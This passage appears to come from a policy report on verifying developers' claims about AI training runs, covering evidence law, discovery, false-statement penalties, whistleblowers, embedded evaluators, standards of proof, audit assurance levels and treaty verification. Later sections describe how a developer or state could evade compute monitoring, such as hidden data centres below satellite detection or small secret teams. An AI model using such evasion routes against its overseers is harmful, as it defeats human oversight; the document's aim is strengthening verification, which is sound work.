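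People disagree about how much the presumption was to blame. The Ministry of Justice, in a statement quoted by BCS, the British professional body for computing, attributed the injustice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which changing the presumption wouldn't fix. Section 69 was also a weaker safeguard than its wording suggests, since in *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's computerised tills. Still, a prosecutor who has to prove that a system works has a reason to ask for its error log. The presumption removed that reason, and the accused couldn't ask for the log because they didn't know it existed.

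Chakrabarti wanted to bring back section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. By the time peers debated a redrafted version in March, they expected the government to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. According to Westminster Brief's record, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany has formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Baroness Kidron asked how an accused person could make their case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged", as Parallel Parliament records. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, leaving the details to the procedural rules and guidance for prosecutors. The bill had become law by 8 May, according to the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

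The Post Office is opposing an appeal over Capture, the accounting software it used before Horizon. In June, Flinders (2026) reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a clear case that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

A regulator that accepts a developer's figure unless somebody produces evidence against it in effect applies much the same presumption. Outsiders then can't justify a request to see the developer's error log, or its July job records, without already having them.

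### Evidence the defence never examined

The European Court of Human Rights has set a limit on this kind of secrecy in criminal trials. *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) concerned a teacher whom Turkish courts had convicted of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because they found that he had used an encrypted messaging app called ByLock. Turkey's intelligence service had obtained the app's server data and held it for months before passing it to prosecutors. The teacher, Yüksel Yalçınkaya, asked for the raw data and an independent examination of it. The courts gave him neither and didn't explain why.

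The judges in Strasbourg found, by 16 votes to 1, a breach of his right to a fair trial. They accepted that a state may have good reasons to withhold some of the raw data from a defendant. But the trial court must then compensate, for example by showing the defendant the decrypted material about him or having an independent expert check the data's integrity. It must also answer his serious objections.

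The ruling protects an accused person against the state, so it wouldn't help a publisher that is suing a developer. It might help a developer facing a large fine, which could make a similar argument if the regulator relied on a secret analysis of its chips or model.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to resist disclosure. A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A judge who wrongly refuses access can correct the mistake later in the case, but nobody can undo a leak. Model weights that cost $100 million to produce fit on a few hard drives, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an early Mistral model. Training data and chat logs also contain personal information about people outside the dispute.

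Some requests are excessive as well. OpenAI complained that the newspapers suing it had in effect asked it to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements. The courts that refused to release TrueAllele's code also had some justification, because testing the program on DNA mixtures with known contributors checks its answers more directly than reading the code does.

These arguments justify limiting who sees the material and where, but they rarely justify withholding it from everyone. In the July dispute, the publisher's expert needs to see only a list of jobs, not the model weights or source code, and can read it in a locked room with no way to copy it. The security argument is strongest against giving outsiders complete copies of model weights, and few tests of a training claim require that. Re-execution needs checkpoints, but an expert can do it on the developer's premises.

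### What a regulator can copy from the courts

American law requires a party to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. Before that, a developer can usually delete its checkpoints and logs unless another rule requires it to keep them. In a similar Canadian case, the immigration service had been deleting daily the spreadsheets its officers used to process visa applications. A federal judge remarked in 2024 that this might not be best practice but didn't order any change.

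Preserved evidence also helps only if someone searches it. According to filings that Cen and colleagues cite from *Kadrey*, Meta's corporate witness testified that the company had found no details of certain downloads, but logs of those downloads surfaced in April 2025. The plaintiffs learned of two internal databases, which Meta had never searched, through a link in a document Meta had produced. Meta didn't search another storage area until September 2025, three months after it won the fair use ruling.

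Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic evidence it should have preserved, because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the evidence can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge must find that the party acted "with the intent to deprive another party of the information's use" before telling the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to that party.

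Some courts used to allow the presumption when a party had only been negligent. The drafters ended this in 2015, reasoning that someone who destroys a file on purpose probably expects its contents to hurt them, while a file lost by accident might have favoured either side. They also wanted to stop companies from keeping every file out of fear.

Suppose the publisher sues in August, and in September an automatic program deletes the July job records because nobody switched it off. That is careless, but the adverse inference requires intent. To prove intent, the publisher would need something like a message in which an engineer suggests letting the program run, and the developer holds the engineers' messages.

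Courts guard secrets with protective orders, which limit who may see the material and how they may use it. Federal judges can also appoint neutral experts, whom both sides may question, but rarely do so. Similarly, New Jersey's highest court ordered the maker of a breathalyser to submit its source code for independent review, which found significant errors.

| Court's remedy | A regulator's version | Main difficulty |
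|---|---|---|
| Duty to preserve once a lawsuit is likely | Duty to keep job records, logs and checkpoints from the first day of a run | Storage, and agreement on what to keep |
| Adverse inference after deliberate destruction | Highest plausible estimate for any missing figure | Developers need clear notice and a chance to rebut it |
| Protective order | Inspection on the developer's premises under a duty of secrecy | The public and copyright holders don't see the evidence |
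| Neutral expert | An examiner whom the regulator chooses | Few qualified people have no ties to a developer |

A regulator can copy all four and improve on the first two. It can require a developer to keep records before any dispute arises. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 200 checkpoints of 800 gigabytes each take up 160 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing them would cost $3,200 a month. Saving the extra numbers needed to resume training exactly might multiply this several times, but storage would still be a tiny part of the cost of the run.

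A regulator also has less need for the intent requirement when the consequence is a duty to notify or run evaluations rather than a lost lawsuit. If the developer of the 10,000-chip run supplied no utilisation records, the regulator could assume 60 per cent utilisation, the top of the usual range, which would give a total of about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer could then produce records to lower that estimate. A fine is different because a missing file alone doesn't prove that anyone broke the law.

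Public bodies can also do checks that no individual could do alone. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud accused thousands of people, none of whom could measure how often it was wrong. The state's auditor general reviewed 22,000 cases and found an error rate of 93 per cent.

### What a false statement costs

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a large company, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, the same as for a faulty training summary. Because negligence is enough, the Commission doesn't have to prove that the provider intended to mislead.

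The fine deters less if detection is unlikely. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the company sees a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, its expected fine is at most €60 million. Random inspections that raised the chance to 50 per cent would increase the maximum expected fine to €300 million without any change in the law.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids the largest developers to misstate their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, and reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The ban doesn't clearly cover a false claim about copyrighted books, and $1 million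 is very little for a company that spends $100 million on one training run.

Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government on a matter within its jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. This applies even if the statement was voluntary and not under oath. Anyone who knowingly gives a false compute figure on behalf of a company in the voluntary federal framework could therefore be personally prosecuted, although prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew it was false. The statute doesn't cover lies to customers or private evaluators, who would have to rely on the laws against fraud and deceptive business practices.

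### Employees who know about the other run

Even when the developer controls the evidence, an employee can tell an investigator which record to ask for. The risk to a dishonest developer grows with the number of people who know. If each of three engineers has an independent 3 per cent chance of reporting a hidden run, the chance that at least one does is about 9 per cent. With 30 engineers, it is about 60 per cent. Real colleagues influence each other, so these figures are only a rough guide.

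The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also protects contractors and former employees. If a company dismisses someone who has made a protected report, it has to prove that it had other, justified grounds. This puts the burden of proof on the side that holds the personnel files, and a rule on training records might similarly put it on the developer that holds those records.

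SB 53's whistleblower provisions are narrower, covering only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An engineer who loads pirated books into a dataset probably isn't one of them, though California's general whistleblower law may protect her if she reports a suspected crime or other legal violation. A federal statute also lets her disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation, but she couldn't safely send the same file to the publisher.

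### Examiners inside the company

Two developers have let outsiders work inside their companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

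| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over reports | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

METR's access at Anthropic looks better suited to finding something unexpected. Someone who can read internal messages and talk to engineers may come across a July run without having to justify a request for its records. An agreed scope works well for questions both sides thought of beforehand, but those are unlikely to include a hidden run. METR's arrangement isn't typical even at Anthropic, whose other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

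Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Those examiners have the authority of a public agency, and a bank can't send them away. METR is there by agreement, which gives it a reason to be tactful if it wants to keep its access. METR does have an advantage in publishing its findings, because bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. Neither arrangement was designed mainly to authenticate training runs, and all four organisations are known for studying what models do, not for auditing compute totals or datasets.

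The right to publish matters most when the findings are unwelcome to the developer. A delay can push a report past the model's release, when customers may have already chosen the model. Even a narrow redaction can remove the one figure a reader needs, such as the total FLOP. The examiner should therefore be free to say that it checked a redacted figure, whether the figure agreed with the developer's public claim, and which records the developer refused to show.

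## How much proof should each decision demand?

An examiner may report that a developer refused to show a record, or that its compute total doesn't match its invoices. The regulator must then decide whether that finding justifies asking more questions, putting the model in a stricter class, or imposing a fine. Courts make similar decisions, and they require more proof when a mistake would do more harm.

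### Four standards

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), which LSU Law reproduces, the US Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof tells judges and juries how confident they should be before they accept a claim. It also divides the risk of error between the two sides. Four American standards are useful here:

- evidence sufficient to support a finding, the lenient test for letting a record in;
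- more likely than not, which decides most civil cases;
- clear and convincing evidence, for civil cases with unusually serious consequences;
- proof beyond a reasonable doubt, for criminal convictions.

Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a state mental hospital indefinitely. According to Justia's summary, the Supreme Court held that "more likely than not" was too low a standard for taking away his liberty and that Texas needed clear and convincing evidence. The Court did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain for a state to reliably meet that standard. A regulator has a similar problem with training runs. If it had to prove a compute total beyond a reasonable doubt from logs that only the developer holds, it would almost never succeed.

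A little arithmetic shows how the cost of error sets the standard. Let $p$ be the probability that a developer's report is false, $F$ the harm of acting against an honest developer, and $M$ the harm of leaving a dishonest one alone. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when $pM$ exceeds $(1-p)F$, which means

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. That fits an ordinary civil case, where a wrong verdict does about the same harm whichever side it goes against. The English judge William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If $F$ is ten times $M$, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. For the decision to open an inquiry, $M$ is the larger harm. If a needless inquiry costs €200,000 and an undetected false report does €4 million of harm, the regulator should open one once the probability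 that the report is false passes about 5 per cent.

Courts mostly refuse to put numbers on their standards, but a regulator could use the same reasoning to choose among them.

| Decision | Harm if the regulator acts wrongly | Harm if it wrongly does nothing | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Staff time, some exposure of secrets | A false report stands and evidence disappears | Evidence that could support a finding |
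| Classify a model as a systemic risk | Unnecessary evaluations and paperwork | A dangerous model escapes evaluation | More likely than not |
| Fine a company for a false report | An honest company loses money and its reputation | Other companies learn that lying pays | Clear and convincing |
| Accuse a state of breaking a treaty | Sanctions, collapse of the treaty, perhaps war | A rival secretly gains an advantage | Close to beyond reasonable doubt |

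Random inspections shouldn't require any suspicion, since being selected at random doesn't accuse a company of anything. The civil standard suits classification partly because the decision is easy to reverse if a provider later finds better records and asks the regulator to look again. A fine for a false report should require clear and convincing evidence because it marks the company as dishonest. Many American states require the same standard in civil fraud cases for that reason. Prosecuting an individual engineer would need proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

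The European Commission isn't bound by this American scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* points out that the world's legal systems share no single approach to evidence and proof. But the comparison of harms doesn't depend on any one country's law.

### Fourteen suspects

As with the tests of articles and of model services, even a good test of compute figures can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose developers declare 200 training runs in a year and under-report the compute of 5. A test catches 90 per cent of false reports and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. On average, it flags 4.5 of the 5 false reports and 9.75 of the 195 honest ones, so only about a third of the flagged reports are false.

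The chance that a developer who fails the test is lying depends on the base rate, which is the share of all reports that are false. Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy to conclude, because 95 per cent of honest developers pass, that one who fails is 95 per cent likely to be lying. If 40 of the 200 reports were false, the same test would flag 36 of them and 8 honest ones, so 82 per cent of the flagged reports would be false. A regulator rarely knows the base rate, because the point of the test is to find out who is lying.

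In this example, a pass is more informative than a failure. The test clears about 186 runs, and on average only 0.5 of them were falsely reported. A pass will become less informative once dishonest developers learn to beat the test.

### What a second test adds

Now suppose the regulator has a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, so that an honest developer who fails one test by accident is no more likely to fail the other. Each failed test multiplies the odds that a report is false by 0.90/0.05, or 18. The odds start at 5 to 195, or about 0.026. They rise to 0.46 after one failure and to 8.3 after two, which is a probability of 89 per cent.

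The regulator can combine the tests in two ways:

| Rule for flagging a run | False reports flagged | Honest reports flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the first test | 4.5 | 9.75 | 32% |
| Fails both tests | 4.05 | 0.49 | 89% |
| Fails either test | 4.95 | 19.0 | 21% |

Requiring both failures protects honest developers but misses about one false report in five. Accepting either failure catches 99 per cent of false reports, but four honest developers are accused for every dishonest one. Either failure is reasonable grounds for opening an inquiry, where a false alarm does little harm. Before imposing a fine, the regulator should require at least both failures.

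Independent tests are hard to find. Suppose a faulty utilisation counter causes half of the first test's false alarms, and the second test reads the same counter. The honest developers affected by the fault would fail both tests, so the two tests together would wrongly flag about 5 honest runs instead of 0.5. Only 44 per cent of the double failures would then be false reports. This is another reason to use an electricity meter or a cloud company's invoice as the second test, even if it is less precise.

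Deciding whether 89 per cent would justify a fine is harder than the formula makes it look. Some legal theorists use probability to combine evidence that points in different directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of a murder suspect whose DNA matches traces from the scene, but a man says he was with her all day. In a well-known objection to this approach, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Any one spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet few people think a court should make him pay on that evidence alone.

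The two failed tests are better evidence than the rodeo's headcount because they concern this developer's run. But the 89 per cent figure still depends partly on how many other developers lie. Before imposing a fine, the regulator should look for evidence specific to the run, such as an invoice for chip-hours that the developer did not report.

### Careless companies and dishonest ones

Auditors have long told clients how far to rely on their conclusions. A financial review gives "limited" assurance and a full audit gives "reasonable" assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) extended this idea to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop the most capable models. The levels differ mainly in how much dishonesty the auditor is prepared for.

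| Level | What the auditor assumes about the company | Time and rough cost | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Its statements are largely true | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed runs, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | It may be careless but isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more | Undisclosed runs, problems in records outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
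| AAL-3, high | It may hide things but hasn't corrupted the monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | It has ample resources and will cheat wherever it can | Continuous; several million dollars a year | New methods of evasion, unknown flaws in the cryptography |

An AAL-2 auditor would read samples of the training logs and the records of how the company allocated its chips, and would repeat some of the company's evaluations. This should expose sloppy record-keeping, but it could easily miss a second training run that nobody mentioned. Only an AAL-3 auditor, after years of access to everything the company does, could report that there had been no undisclosed run above an agreed size.

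Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Those are sensible steps for finding weak safety practices, which is the group's main concern. But a regulator that wants to confirm that total compute stayed below a threshold needs AAL-3, which they say isn't yet feasible. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The AAL-4 date looks optimistic because it depends on tamper-evident hardware and cryptographic records that other researchers expect to take longer.

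The levels also don't translate into probabilities. Nobody has run AAL-3 audits on a set of honest and dishonest companies and counted the mistakes, so a regulator can't put an error rate into the formula above. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that could carry out such audits, which is a reason to run that experiment before relying on the labels.

### When the suspect is a state

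A government that signs an AI treaty may break it, or may help one of its companies to do so. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, therefore plan for a "covert adversary", a state that follows the rules only to the extent that it might get caught. They also assume that it can split large training runs between small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly plan for states determined to hide violations, and propose six layers of checks:

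1. security features inside AI chips;
2. devices that record the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure physical signals such as power use;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence agencies.

Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance without the others, so it would have to establish that declared computations happened as described, that they obeyed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else, and that there were no undeclared data centres. A cheater will violate whichever of these four conditions is hardest to check. If a layer had a 95 per cent chance of exposing a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, it would have about a 30 per cent chance of catching such a cheater.

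Combining layers helps only if they fail for different reasons. Harack and colleagues give the example of two independent checks that a cheater could evade with probabilities of 20 and 5 per cent, which leaves a 1 per cent chance of evading both. But a state could weaken all three layers that rely on people by using a small, closely watched team. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, which suggests plenty of potential witnesses, but they expect automation to reduce the number of people a run needs. Much of the technology for the chip and sensor layers doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it, and Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to get around it until it improves substantially.

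Small violations could also go undetected. The six-layer scheme covers the use of thousands of chips over several months. It might verify a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it, so it could miss a few pirated books.

Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, ruling out a secret project would be much harder, and inspectors would have to watch the declared hardware for physical tampering.

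The search for hidden chips looks like the weakest part of all these plans. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight treaty proposals, including the two just described, and found that they focus mostly on controlling chips that inspectors already know about. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips by its unusual cooling equipment, though this figure comes from a single study. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. If a state deliberately hides its chips, a secret site with anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000 of them can't be ruled out.

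That leaves room for serious violations. The hypothetical run on 10,000 H100s in the EU example reached $10^{25}$ FLOP in a month. The strictest of the eight proposals would ban runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, which the same chips could reach in about three days. Two others set the limit at $10^{27}$ FLOP, which those chips would need about eight years to reach. A treaty with a strict limit might therefore be safer in principle but much harder to verify.

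Searching for smaller sites would also bring back the base-rate problem. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings that could hold 1,000 chips, only one of them does, and an aerial survey flags 1 per cent of the rest by mistake. Inspectors would have to visit about 1,000 wrongly flagged buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after someone finds a violation.

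### How sure is sure enough?

States have signed treaties knowing they might miss some cheating. Harack and colleagues report that US Secretary of State George Shultz, defending a missile treaty in 1988, said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. For chemical weapons, they waited decades for a way to verify a treaty before agreeing to one. Baker and colleagues give 90 per cent confidence as an illustration of what a verifier might accept.

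Signing a treaty and accusing someone of breaking it require different levels of confidence. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security services. Other governments took his behaviour as a sign of hidden weapons, but after the 2003 invasion searchers didn't find the stockpiles they expected. A refusal to cooperate can justify further inspections, but it is dangerous to treat it as proof.

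The International Court of Justice dealt with both sides of this problem in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. Britain alleged that Albania had arranged for Yugoslavia to lay them, but the court found the evidence too weak for such a grave charge. It did hold that Albania must have known about the mines. Because Albania controlled the area, the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The same approach seems fair when a state controls all the data centres in question. The accuser may use indirect evidence, but more serious charges still require stronger evidence.

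A verifier with weaker evidence has options short of an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then investigating the suspicious site more closely, using more intrusive methods, demanding that some chips be switched off, and finally imposing partial penalties. Partial penalties would discourage repeated ambiguous violations but would also punish some innocent states, so they need more proof than the earlier steps.

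### Courts, auditors and inspectors

Like a court, a regulator can set its standard of proof before it sees the evidence, say who must prove what, and let the accused respond. It can also keep investigators from deciding the penalty. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency reports apparent violations mainly to the UN Security Council and leaves enforcement to states.

Trials differ from regulatory screening in other ways. Somebody usually has to suspect a wrong and pay lawyers before a civil case begins, so real wrongs are probably much more common among lawsuits than among the 200 runs that a regulator screens. The same evidence of a wrong can therefore justify more confidence in court. A court also has to settle the dispute, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. A regulator can record that it doesn't know and look again in three months,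 while the run is still going and the logs still exist.

The most important difference is that a regulator often has no opposing party to challenge what the company says. In the publisher's lawsuit, two sides with money at stake attack each other's evidence. When a regulator deals with the company alone, the company supplies the records, explains them and knows the technology better. If the regulator accepts a false explanation, nobody involved has a reason to object.

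Some would reply that auditors and arms inspectors are better models than courts, since they also supervise continuing activity without an opponent present. They draw random samples and make unannounced visits. Nuclear inspectors also check separately whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete, which matches the distinction between positive and negative claims about a training run. Auditors' and inspectors' conclusions can also expire, whereas a court's judgment is meant to be final. Brundage and colleagues want an AI audit to lapse automatically when the company makes a material change.

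But these professions have a mixed record. Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to look too hard. Wirecard, a German payments company, got clean audits for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay AI auditors. According to Baker and colleagues, the nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from their own inspections.

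Auditing and inspection are still better models for routine supervision, but a trial is the better model once the regulator wants to punish a company. The company's lawyers will then challenge the evidence by asking how often the regulator's test flags honest developers and whether the second test used the same log as the first. A company has no reason to ask such questions when the regulator clears it by mistake, so the regulator should assign someone on its own staff to ask them.
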